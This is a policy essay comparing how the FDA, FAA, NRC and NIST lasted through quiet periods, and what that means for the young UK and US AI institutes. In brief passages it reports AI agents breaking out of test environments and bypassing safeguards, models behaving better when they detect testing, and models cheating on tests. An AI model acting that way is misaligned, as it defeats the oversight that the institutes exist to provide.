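# How the FAA, FDA, NIST and nuclear regulators outlasted their founding crises, and what AI institutes can learn from them

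## The four agencies and the AI institutes

Several United States government agencies do mainly technical work. Their staff test, measure, inspect and license things that most people cannot judge for themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and directs air traffic, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the country's units of measurement. All four have kept their expert staff, funding and place in government for more than fifty years, including long stretches when the public had little reason to think about them.

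AI institutes are government organisations that test and study advanced AI models, and they are much younger than the four agencies. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, largely out of fear that advanced AI might escape human control. If that danger proves manageable, the institutes will need other reasons to exist and other ways to keep their staff and budgets. People in AI policy sometimes use "peacetime" to describe years when no recent disaster keeps a technology's dangers in public view. "Quiet period" is a plainer term. The older agencies have been through quiet periods with mixed success, and how they managed them is worth studying.

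### How the four agencies began

The FDA oversees food, medicines, vaccines, medical devices and cosmetics. Its strongest power is its veto over new drugs, which no company may sell in the United States until FDA reviewers accept the evidence that they are safe and effective. The agency descends from a government chemistry bureau that began policing adulterated food and drugs under a 1906 law, which did not require companies to test medicines before selling them. In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee shipped Elixir Sulfanilamide, a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of an antibacterial drug. Its chemist had used diethylene glycol, a poison, as the solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Massengill had not broken the law by skipping safety tests, so FDA inspectors had to seize the stock for mislabelling, because the word "elixir" implied that the product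 contained alcohol and it did not. In June 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

Even then, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA raised no objection within a set time, and it never had to prove that the drug worked. Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, caused severe malformations in about ten thousand babies. The United States saw only a small number of cases because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had found the safety data inadequate and held up the American application. When newspapers reported the story in July 1962, it revived a drug bill that had nearly died in the Senate. The amendments passed that October gave the FDA its main modern power by requiring proof of effectiveness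 from controlled trials and ending automatic approval.

The FAA writes the safety rules for civil flying, certifies aircraft designs, airlines and pilots, and employs the air traffic controllers. It is much larger than the other three agencies because it is an operator as well as a regulator. On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7, both out of Los Angeles, collided over the Grand Canyon, and all 128 people on board died. Controllers did not separate traffic in that airspace, so the crews had to watch for other aircraft themselves. At the time one body ran air traffic control, another wrote the safety rules, and the armed forces managed much of the airspace on their own. Two more collisions, each between an airliner and a military jet, followed in the spring of 1958. On 23 August 1958 President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act, which put the rules and traffic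 control under a single Federal Aviation Agency. It became the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967, when it moved into the new Department of Transportation.

The NRC licenses the construction and operation of civilian reactors, inspects them, and can order one to shut down. Five commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, run it. It came out of the breakup of an older agency rather than an accident. From 1954 that agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and by the early 1970s many critics thought the two jobs incompatible. The oil shock of 1973 added pressure for a separate energy research agency. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which split the commission, on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975. The accident that most people connect with it, the partial meltdown at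 Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, came four years later, on 28 March 1979. The NRC already had its powers by then, but the accident raised doubts about how well it had used them, and the presidential commission that investigated blamed both the NRC and the utility.

NIST's scientists maintain the physical standards behind American units of measurement, calibrate instruments for paying customers, and publish technical guidance, on cybersecurity for instance, that companies mostly adopt by choice. NIST is not a regulator and cannot license a product or take one off the market. Congress founded it as the National Bureau of Standards on 3 March 1901 because industry wanted it. Electrical firms especially were trading in units that no American laboratory could reliably check, and instrument makers often had to send their work to Germany or Britain for calibration. Congress gave the bureau its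 present name in 1988, when worries about foreign competition led it to expand the bureau's role in helping manufacturers.

A founding crisis is a disaster or scandal that leads a legislature to create an agency or give it its main powers. By that definition, only the FDA and the FAA had one. This matters for any comparison with AI, because an institute founded out of a fear that has since faded is in a different position from one that was not founded out of fear. NIST is useful here mainly as proof that a technical body can last for 125 years because its work is needed. It is also the closest of the four to the AI institutes, since its staff test and measure and leave decisions to others.

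The other complication is that crises kept recurring. The FDA faced the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 and an outbreak of fungal meningitis from contaminated injections in 2012. The NRC had Three Mile Island, then Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, which both happened abroad but raised hard questions at home. Aviation came closest to a long calm. Between the Colgan Air crash of February 2009 and the collision over the Potomac in January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one person. But during that period two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, whose design the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. So none of these agencies is a pure case of a regulator lasting for decades without a new crisis. The evidence comes from the intervals between crises, and some of the agencies' apparent endurance may only reflect a new crisis arriving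 before they weakened.

The table compares the size of the four agencies. Its figures are rounded and describe the mid-2020s, and the staff counts are less reliable than the budgets because of the federal layoffs of 2025. The NIST budget figure comes from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two of the institute's directors. The figure excludes $663m that members of Congress directed to particular projects in fiscal 2026, much of it for construction outside NIST.

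| Agency | Founding | Main powers | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Law of 1906; main powers in 1938 and 1962, after drug disasters | Approves drugs and many devices before sale; inspects factories | 16,000–18,000 | About $7bn |
| FAA | 1958, after the Grand Canyon collision | Certifies aircraft, airlines and pilots; runs air traffic control | About 45,000 | More than $20bn |
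| NRC | 1975, from the split of the Atomic Energy Commission | Licenses and inspects reactors; can order shutdowns | Under 3,000 | Just under $1bn |
| NIST | 1901, at industry's request | None over companies; measurement, calibration, voluntary guidance | About 3,000 | $1.18bn |

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute began in 2023 as a taskforce under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak, who turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the Labour government that followed renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. Ministers said it would concentrate on security risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

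The AI Security Institute's staff test leading models before and after companies release them, brief ministers and allied governments, and do their own research. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, many from AI companies, and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5bn. It gives away its testing software, Inspect, which other countries' institutes use. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have set up bodies of the same type, often with British help.

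AISI cannot compel companies to cooperate. No act of Parliament established it, and it sees unreleased models because the companies agree to show them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anything will happen when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. An FDA reviewer in Kelsey's position could keep a drug off the market by declining to approve it, whereas an AISI scientist with the same doubts can only tell the company and the minister.

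The weakness showed in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that access resumed after 17 days. Nobody had broken a law or a contract that Britain could enforce. The British government has since proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a broad power to inspect AI developers and test their models, while Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes something closer to a duty to learn from AI-related cyber incidents. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

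An institute without a statute is also easy to move. Until July 2026 AISI sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Then Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the department within days. AISI was transferred to the Cabinet Office (*Machinery of Government changes*, 2026), which was arguably a promotion, since the Cabinet Office serves the prime minister. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reports worry among people who work with the government that AI policy was now split among too many places, with AISI at the centre and other AI work spread over the business and culture departments. A prime minister who can move an institute to the centre of government in a week can presumably move it out again just as quickly.

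AISI's funding has so far been steady. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) planned to give it £66m in 2025/26 and then £60m a year up to 2029/30 to keep existing work going. Because the £60m was fixed in cash terms, inflation would have reduced its value each year. Over the same period, the department planned modest cash increases for the National Measurement System, the British programme closest to NIST's core work. A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120m, equal to two years of the planned budget. Spread over four years, this would raise AISI's annual budget by half.

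### The US centre inside NIST

The American institute has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it in NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an order that fits the last change, under which the executive branch writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

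The centre's tasks have changed along with its name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre is industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It is meant to reach voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and examine foreign systems for hidden backdoors. It is also meant to help guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. None of the listed tasks concerns AI systems that escape their developers' control, although the centre's researchers have written about the related subject of models that cheat on tests. Like AISI, the centre depends on developers' consent to its tests.

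The US centre is very small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its budget as $10m a year, roughly an eighth of what Britain spends on AISI. The centre has also struggled to keep a director. One lasted days in April 2026 and the next a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then. Officials at the centre now report informally to the White House as well.

The administration has asked for more money for the AI centre. Gates and Szakal put the centre's current budget line at $11.0m, a little above the press figure, and the request for fiscal 2027 at $28.0m. The same request would cut NIST's overall budget by 28 per cent, from $1,183.9m (excluding projects chosen by members of Congress) to $854.0m. A House markup would give NIST $1,025.2m on the same basis, but Congress had not settled the final budget when the two directors presented these figures in June.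 In the stated purposes of the centre's extra $17m, American dominance over foreign competitors comes before testing for cyber, chemical or biological threats.

### The misalignment rationale

The misalignment rationale for funding an AI institute is that an AI system pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend could cause a catastrophe. Companies are building systems that act on their own for longer and with wider access to computers, money and research tools. Developers train these systems on examples and rewards, which shape behaviour but don't guarantee what a system will aim at in situations that training never covered. Testing may miss the problem, because a capable model may detect a test and behave better than it otherwise would. If such a system did serious harm, the harm would fall on the public as well as on the company and its customers. A developer under pressure to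 release first therefore has too little reason to look hard for the problem. Outsiders cannot look for it without access and expertise, so the case is for a public body that has both.

AISI's directors made a version of this case in November 2026. In de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they describe current safety techniques as limited, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors say the prospect of AI improving itself without people involved "has come a lot closer in recent months". They call themselves highly uncertain about where this leads, but their argument requires only that nobody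 can yet show the danger to be small.

Three things would therefore weaken it. The most direct is a good safety technique, such as a reliable way to read a system's aims from its internal workings, together with evidence that it keeps working as models grow more capable. Another is a long stall in capabilities, since much of the worry is about systems that do not exist yet. The third is years in which companies and governments let AI agents do important work and nothing terrible happens. This is rather poor evidence, because a system that behaves well while closely watched may not do so later, but I still expect it would count for most with a finance ministry.

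If the rationale did weaken, more than half of the AI Security Institute's agenda would survive, at least on paper. The institute gives seven examples of its research areas. Three of them (alignment, control and autonomy) exist mostly because a system might not do what people want. The other four are cyber misuse, safeguards against misuse, AI's influence on people's views, and the resilience of society. These would make sense even if every model obeyed its user perfectly, since some users mean harm.

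But other bodies want those subjects too. Britain already has a National Cyber Security Centre. According to HM Treasury, the package that gave AISI its £120m also included £100m for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £70m for a centre that will use AI tools to find software vulnerabilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who are friendly to AISI, see growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits, and want it to also support a British industry of AI testers. AISI has the fewest rivals in government on misalignment, so losing that subject would harm it more than three items on a list of seven suggests.

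The American centre's official tasks already leave out misalignment, but it is hard to learn much from its example. An administration that dropped the subject left the centre tiny, then asked Congress to multiply its budget by two and a half, citing national security and competition with China. Politics explains both decisions at least as well as any change in the danger does.

### Why late 2026 is not a quiet period

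All of this is a hypothesis about the future. In the autumn of 2026 AI's dangers were in public view. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described AI agents that had broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named loss of control as a risk to hospitals and utilities, and announced planning for serious incidents involving autonomous agents. In late November a cyberattack took services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. The investigation was still open, but the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had been used, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the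 previous six months combined, and called the rise of AI as a political issue since July "unbelievable", The Straits Times reported.

This kind of attention brings money. The Prime Minister's Office lists another £500m in the autumn Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It is less clear whether attention also brings legislation. AISI still works without a statute after three years, whereas Congress passed the 1938 drug act about eight months after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths and the aviation act 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision.

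## Why support for a safety agency falls when nothing goes wrong

Years without accidents can mean that a safety agency is working well or that the technology was never very dangerous. The ministers and legislators who set the agency's budget see the same record in both cases, and the longer the calm lasts, the more reasonable it seems to question the agency's funding.

### What quiet years can show

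Suppose a minister expects about one serious accident every ten years but is very unsure of the figure. Statisticians often describe this kind of uncertainty with a gamma distribution, here with a shape of 1 and a rate parameter of 10 years. Dividing the shape by the rate parameter gives the expected number of accidents a year, 0.1. As time passes, the minister adds the number of accidents to the shape and the number of years to the rate parameter. After 20 years without an accident, the expected number is 1/30 a year, or one accident every thirty years, so the danger seems to have fallen by two thirds.

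This reasoning is sound for the accident rate while the agency is operating. But whether to close the agency depends on what the rate would be without it, which is much harder to learn.

If accidents arrive at random at a steady yearly rate *r*, the chance of 20 quiet years is e^(−20*r*). This is 67 per cent at a rate of 0.02 and 14 per cent at a rate of 0.1, so 20 quiet years are about five times as likely at the lower rate. The minister can be fairly confident that the rate is low. But it could be low because the technology is safe, or because the agency has reduced a dangerous technology's accident rate to 0.02. The table also includes a third possibility, a dangerous technology with a useless agency, and gives all three equal starting odds.

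| Explanation | Accidents a year with the agency | Accidents a year without it | Chance of 20 quiet years | Probability after 20 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe technology | 0.02 | 0.02 | 67% | 45% |
| Dangerous technology, effective agency | 0.02 | 0.1 | 67% | 45% |
| Dangerous technology, useless agency | 0.1 | 0.1 | 14% | 9% |

The safe technology and the effective agency are equally likely before and after the 20 quiet years, and another century of calm would not change that. But the calm makes the useless agency unlikely, so the probability that closing the agency would cause more accidents rises from 33 to 45 per cent. A minister who worked through the table would be a little more reluctant to close the agency after the 20 years than before them, while one who had only watched the expected accident rate fall would probably be more willing to close it.

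To judge whether a technology is safe in itself or safe because an agency regulates it well, a minister needs evidence from times or places without the agency, such as earlier decades or other countries. Near misses can also help. The FAA can point to the collisions of the 1950s, although aircraft have changed a lot since then. An AI institute that justifies itself by the risk of misalignment has no earlier series of catastrophes for comparison. The assumption of a steady accident rate also fits AI poorly, because developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, and a record without accidents on the old models is weak evidence about the new ones.

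### How attention moves on

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, gave the best-known account of how public interest in a problem rises and falls, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, hardly anyone except experts worries about the problem. Then a crisis alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Once they find out what a solution would cost, their interest gradually declines and other issues take its place. After that, the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, though on average still more than before the crisis.

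Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) used data to look for the cycle that Downs had described from his own impressions. They counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or closed one of its organisations, reasoning that governments reorganise the areas they are paying attention to. In almost every policy area, reorganisation had a clear peak decade. They compared these peaks with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve areas, public concern and reorganisation peaked in the same decade, and in four others reorganisation peaked in the decade after.

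The decline was only partial. In five areas that peaked in the middle of the period, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. Peters and Hogwood attribute this to the programmes and agencies that a surge of public interest creates, which outlast it and have staff and clients who will defend them. The result fits what Downs expected, though the comparison is rather weak because the data start in 1933 and the period before the peak decade is sometimes only seven years.

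People can also support a cause without paying much attention to it. Downs's own example was the environment, and Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment* describes large majorities of Americans, across all classes, who want it kept safe and want the federal government to play a substantial part. The same people know little about the legislation and leave the details to their representatives. An agency can survive for a long time on such passive approval, but it helps less in a budget negotiation, where somebody has to speak up for the agency.

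Not every technology goes through the cycle. Nisbet (2006) examined 25 years of coverage of plant biotechnology in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. The subject stayed much less controversial in the United States than elsewhere, for reasons that remain unclear.

When the public stops watching a regulator, most of those who keep watching have money at stake. The political scientist Marver Bernstein based a theory of regulatory decline on this pattern in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). In his account, a regulatory commission is created after a long campaign against an industry's abuses. In its youth it takes on the industry energetically but with little experience, while the public assumes that the new law has settled the matter. In maturity it hears mainly from the companies it regulates, follows its own precedents and avoids fights. By old age it is protecting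 the industry, and its budget and staff stagnate until a scandal forces reform.

Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, observed that this theory had dominated discussion of regulatory problems. The usual example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress set up in 1887 to restrain the railways and which critics later accused of sheltering railways and road hauliers from competition. The FDA fits the theory less well. It got its main modern power in 1962, 56 years after the law it first enforced, when on Bernstein's timetable it should have been in decline. Bernstein could fairly reply that thalidomide was the kind of scandal that revives an ageing agency, but then an agency's condition depends much more on how recently it had a crisis than on its age.

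Bernstein was also writing about commissions that mostly set prices and decided which companies could compete. Companies gain a lot when that kind of regulator is friendly to them. Airlines would like cheap safety rules too, but one airline's crash can frighten passengers away from all of them, so the industry has some interest in an effective regulator.

Other scholars thought the same ties between agencies and industries helped agencies survive. Downs had argued in an earlier book, *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die, because its links with the groups it serves grow stronger over time. If both men were right, some agencies last because they have stopped challenging the companies they regulate, so a long life is poor evidence that an agency is still doing its job.

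### How politicians judge an agency

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) tests the idea that agencies simply become safer from closure as they age. It models a politician who has created an agency and must decide when, if ever, to close it. The politician knows how much trouble the average agency causes but must learn from experience how much this one causes.

The model includes two kinds of bad event. A "defection" is an act by an agency against the politician's wishes, and a "failure" is a malfunction that nobody wanted. Both occur at random, at rates that differ between agencies, and the harm to the politician varies from one event to the next. Agencies rarely make the news for doing well, so the politician learns about them almost entirely from bad events. For simplicity, the model keeps each agency's rates fixed, so an agency cannot improve.

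The politician keeps a kind of running score for the agency:

*S*(*t*) = *z*₀ + *Z*(*t*) − *λt*

Here *z*₀ is the starting point, *Z*(*t*) is the total cost of the agency's defections and failures up to year *t*, and *λ* is the yearly cost of an average agency. The score jumps when something goes wrong and falls in every year when nothing does. The politician closes the agency the first time the score passes a fixed barrier. That barrier is higher than the cost of closing it, because closure is practically irreversible and waiting for more information can be worthwhile.

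Suppose the average agency does its politician one unit of damage a year, so each quiet year lowers an agency's score by one. The score starts at zero, and the agency closes if it reaches the barrier at 5. A scandal that does 8 units of damage at the end of the first year raises the score from −1 to 7, and the agency closes. After ten quiet years, the same scandal raises the score from −10 to −2, and the agency survives easily.

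The model predicts that an agency's risk of closure starts at zero, because politicians need time to learn how good the agency is. The risk rises to a single peak as the worst agencies reach the point where politicians close them. It then falls, because most of the remaining agencies are good, and some of them never reach that point.

So in this model quiet years help an agency, which seems to contradict the idea that calm wears away support. This happens because Carpenter and Lewis treat the benefit of having the agency as settled when the politician creates it, so the politician never starts to doubt that the danger is real. The model describes well how a calm decade improves a safety agency's record, but it leaves out how the same calm makes the agency's work look less necessary.

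Carpenter and Lewis also predict that, contrary to what most people expect, politicians will close fewer agencies when deficits are high. Closing an agency costs money straight away, in severance pay, relocation and deals to win over its supporters. The government also usually keeps the agency's duties and has to pay someone else to carry them out.

To test this, Carpenter and Lewis studied 398 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 and did not intend to be temporary. By the end of 1997 it had closed 227 of them (57 per cent). The yearly risk of closure rose and then fell, but unevenly. They put the peak at five years in their opening summary and at twelve in their conclusion, and one of their tests cannot distinguish year two from year five. The evidence for the early rise is weaker than for the later decline, since in that test the difference between the first and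 fifth years is only just significant at the 10 per cent level. The decline is also uneven, with the estimated risk in years 17 to 19 close to the early peak.

The deficit result also supported Carpenter and Lewis's argument. They estimated that an agency living under constant deficits was over 15 percentage points more likely to last 50 years than one under constant surpluses. This may be because governments with money to spare build larger agencies and fold older ones into them, as happened when the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four smaller bodies. When Carpenter and Lewis allowed for the number of new agencies each year, the deficit effect shrank, and it was no longer statistically significant in one of their three types of model.

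In the model, the politician can only keep the agency or close it. Finance ministries can also keep it open and cut its budget. Carpenter and Lewis left out agencies that lost most of their money without formally closing, arguing that such cases are rare and often lead to closure anyway. A deficit could therefore protect an agency from closure and still cause it to lose a good part of its staff.

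### How often agencies die

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) made federal agencies look almost indestructible. Kaufman found that only 27 of the agencies that existed in 1923, about 15 per cent, had disappeared by 1973. But Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reported that 62 per cent of the agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997. (The article's counts, 251 out of 426, give 59 per cent.) Glor (2013) reviewed studies of how often organisations die and found the highest average rate in the US federal government, having expected it in private companies.

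Part of the gap between Kaufman's and Lewis's results comes from sampling. Kaufman's two snapshots missed every agency that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973, and including them would have raised the death rate. Kaufman also looked only at bodies inside the executive departments.

The rest comes from how Lewis and Kaufman defined an agency's death. Lewis recorded one when the government eliminated an agency and all its functions, or when an agency's name, location and functions all changed. After such a change, many of the staff might still do much of the same work. Kaufman recorded a death only when the boundary around a group of people had disappeared.

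Researchers disagree about whether the National Archives became a new agency in 1949, when it moved into another agency, took a new name and gained responsibility for federal records. Lewis counts it as a new agency because of these changes. *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, by Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, counts it as the same agency because it kept its leader, staff and building.

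A stricter rule for counting agency deaths would lower Lewis's death rate more for some types of agency than for others. The tables in Peters and Hogwood add up to 973 replacements and only about 310 closures, so excluding replacements would remove three quarters of the deaths in their data. Kuipers and colleagues applied a strict rule to 142 independent agencies, which sit outside the main departments. They counted one agency as the successor to another only if it had a new name, structure, tasks and leadership. Even so, 52 per cent of the agencies had died by the end of 2011, and only eight of those 74 deaths were mergers, absorptions or replacements. Kaufman's low figure is therefore probably due at least as much to the agencies he missed as to his definition.

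The difference probably exists because a minister can easily merge or rename an office inside a department, while an independent agency has a clearer beginning and end. The counting rule matters most for offices inside larger bodies, and both AI institutes are such offices.

Lewis found that politics was a main cause of agency closures. An agency's yearly risk of closure was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the one who created it, and roughly twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress. Agencies created by legislation were about half as likely to close as those that presidents or departments had set up on their own authority.

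Kuipers and colleagues found that 60 per cent of closures happened under a president of the same party as the agency's creator, which seems to conflict with Lewis's finding. But nearly half of the closed agencies were both created and abolished under Roosevelt and Truman, when Democrats held the White House for twenty years and a new agency could not have faced a hostile president. A raw count of closures doesn't account for this, whereas Lewis's method compares the risk in friendly and hostile years. The 60 per cent figure does show that an agency should not rely on presidents from its creator's party to protect it.

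Kuipers and colleagues found that agencies with the smallest budgets were the most likely to close. Competition for money and support did the most harm to agencies between three and nine years old, especially after the president who created them had left office. Changes to an agency's stated mission had no measurable effect on its chance of closing.

### The renamed AI institutes

The American AI centre still counts as surviving under Lewis's rule for agency deaths. It has changed its name twice and its tasks have shifted, but it has stayed inside NIST, so it meets only two of the three conditions for death. Lewis's rule for births is looser, and a new name and different functions are enough to make a new agency. By that rule, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was arguably a new agency in June 2025, and the AI Safety Institute had ended after about a year and a half.

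AISI is harder to classify because it has moved as well as changed its name. Lewis does not count a simple renaming or the transfer of a whole agency as a death, so neither change would qualify by itself. But a researcher who compared only the institute of late 2023 with that of late 2026 would find a new name, location and remit, and might well record a death. That would be a strange conclusion, because the institute has kept testing models throughout. The stricter rule of Kuipers and colleagues gives a more sensible answer, since it also requires a break in organisation and leadership.

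Neither institute would have appeared in Lewis's data, even if AISI were American, because Lewis left out research institutions and offices too small for the government's own directory. The 62 per cent figure is therefore not a forecast for AI institutes.

The risk factors probably apply better to the two AI institutes. Both have just turned three, both are small compared with the other agencies in this report, and the leaders who founded them have left office. AISI also lacks a statute. But both have survived a change of governing party, which is one of the most dangerous times for an agency in Lewis's data.

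Budget cuts may be a greater worry than formal closure. If Congress agreed to the cut the administration has requested for NIST, the agency would still count as a survivor in every one of these studies.

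## Approvals, inspections and calibrations as permanent work

An agency's budget is hard to cut when companies need the agency to do business. If Congress closed the FDA and left the drug law in place, no new medicine could legally reach the market, and drug companies would be among the first to ask for the agency back, even after fifty years without a scandal.

The effect of an approval law depends partly on what happens when the agency doesn't finish a review in time. Before 1962, a new drug was approved automatically unless the FDA objected within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, so an understaffed agency would have let drugs through by default. Since 1962, an unfinished review has kept the drug off the market, so a shortage of reviewers costs companies money and gives them a reason to want the agency well staffed.

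### One cycle at each agency

A drug company first tests a promising compound in the laboratory and on animals. It sends the FDA the results with a plan for testing on people, and can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Human trials usually have three phases. Researchers look for a safe dose in a few dozen volunteers, then test whether the drug seems to work in up to a few hundred patients, and finally run controlled trials with hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then submits the results in an application for approval. FDA doctors and statisticians check the data, and inspectors may visit the factory and the hospitals that ran the trials. The agency then approves the drug or sends a letter listing the problems.

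These applications have grown much longer. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that one manufacturer, Parke-Davis, sent the FDA 27 pages about a drug in 1938, 12,370 pages about a contraceptive in 1962, and about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, about an anaesthetic in 1968.

Approving a drug creates more work for the FDA. The manufacturer must report serious and unexpected side effects to the agency within 15 days, and needs its agreement before making major changes to the label or the manufacturing process. Inspectors return to the factory. If new dangers appear, the agency can demand further studies or stronger warnings, or withdraw its approval.

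An aircraft manufacturer needs three kinds of FAA certificate. The type certificate covers the design. The FAA and the company agree which rules apply, add special conditions for features that the existing rules do not cover, and decide how the company will show that it meets each requirement. Years of analysis, ground tests and flight tests follow, and company employees do many of the checks on the FAA's behalf. The production certificate covers the factory's ability to build aircraft that match the design. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

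Once aircraft are in service, manufacturers and airlines must report certain kinds of failure. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or ground them. It issues hundreds of these in a typical year, and most concern cracks, worn parts and other faults that never make the news. The FAA gave up a little of its control in July 2025, when it adopted a rule that lets the makers of more light aircraft declare that their aircraft meet industry standards instead of applying for a type certificate.

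A company that wants to build a reactor can apply to the NRC for a construction permit and later an operating licence, or for both together. NRC engineers check the company's analysis of possible accidents, an independent committee of experts reviews the safety case, and opponents can request a hearing. The first licence lasts up to 40 years. The NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time, after checking that the owner has a plan for managing ageing parts such as the reactor vessel, cables and concrete.

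The NRC also keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Since 2000 it has combined their findings with figures from the owner, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, in its Reactor Oversight Process. Staff give each finding a colour. Where they can calculate the risk, the colour depends on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core:

| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
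|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Anything worse than green leads to extra inspections, and a plant with enough serious findings may have to shut down. This work kept the NRC busy when its licensing of new plants had almost stopped. For nearly thirty years before 2007, no company applied to build a new power reactor, but about a hundred existing reactors still needed inspections, licence changes and, eventually, licence renewals.

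At NIST, customers decide when the cycle starts. A calibration laboratory might send in a set of weights. NIST scientists compare them with the institute's own standards and return them with a report giving their mass and the uncertainty of the measurement. The laboratory then uses the weights to calibrate other people's instruments. Specialists call an unbroken chain of such comparisons traceability. Weights wear and instruments drift, so laboratories send them back every few years.

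NIST also sells more than a thousand Standard Reference Materials. These are stable batches of substances such as steel, blood serum and peanut butter, whose composition or properties NIST has measured very carefully. If a medical laboratory measures the cholesterol in NIST's serum and gets the wrong answer, it knows its method needs adjusting. Customers have to buy more when they use up the material or its certificate expires.

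| Agency | Who comes | What the agency learns | What would stop if it closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Companies with a new drug or a major change to an old one | Unpublished trial data, side effects, factory conditions | New drugs at once; old ones would stay on sale with nobody watching for side effects |
| FAA | Aircraft makers and airlines | Test results; faults that recur across a fleet | Air traffic control and deliveries of new aircraft at once; later, orders to fix new faults |
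| NRC | Reactor builders and owners | Equipment failures and the daily running of each plant | New licences at once; control-room operators' own licences would all expire within six years |
| NIST | Laboratories and manufacturers, mostly by choice | Which measurements industry struggles to make | Little at first; measurements would drift, and some customers would go abroad |

Closing any of the three regulators would hurt companies immediately, while much of the harm to public safety would come later and attract less notice. A recurring legal duty therefore protects approvals better than it protects surveillance. A finance ministry could spend years cutting the staff who read side-effect reports before anyone outside the agency objected.

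Other agencies have made some of NIST's work compulsory in practice. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, requires power stations to check their emission monitors with gases traceable to NIST. AI institutes also have plenty of recurring work, because developers release new models every few months. But AISI and its American counterpart still depend on developers agreeing to their tests.

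### How a veto gives the FDA leverage

Daniel Carpenter, who built the model of agency closure with Lewis, has also written a history of drug regulation, *Reputation and Power* (2010). He argues that the FDA's reputation has been the main source of its power and also one of the main limits on it. He defines reputation as the beliefs an audience holds about an organisation. Patients, doctors, companies and members of Congress can believe different things about the same agency.

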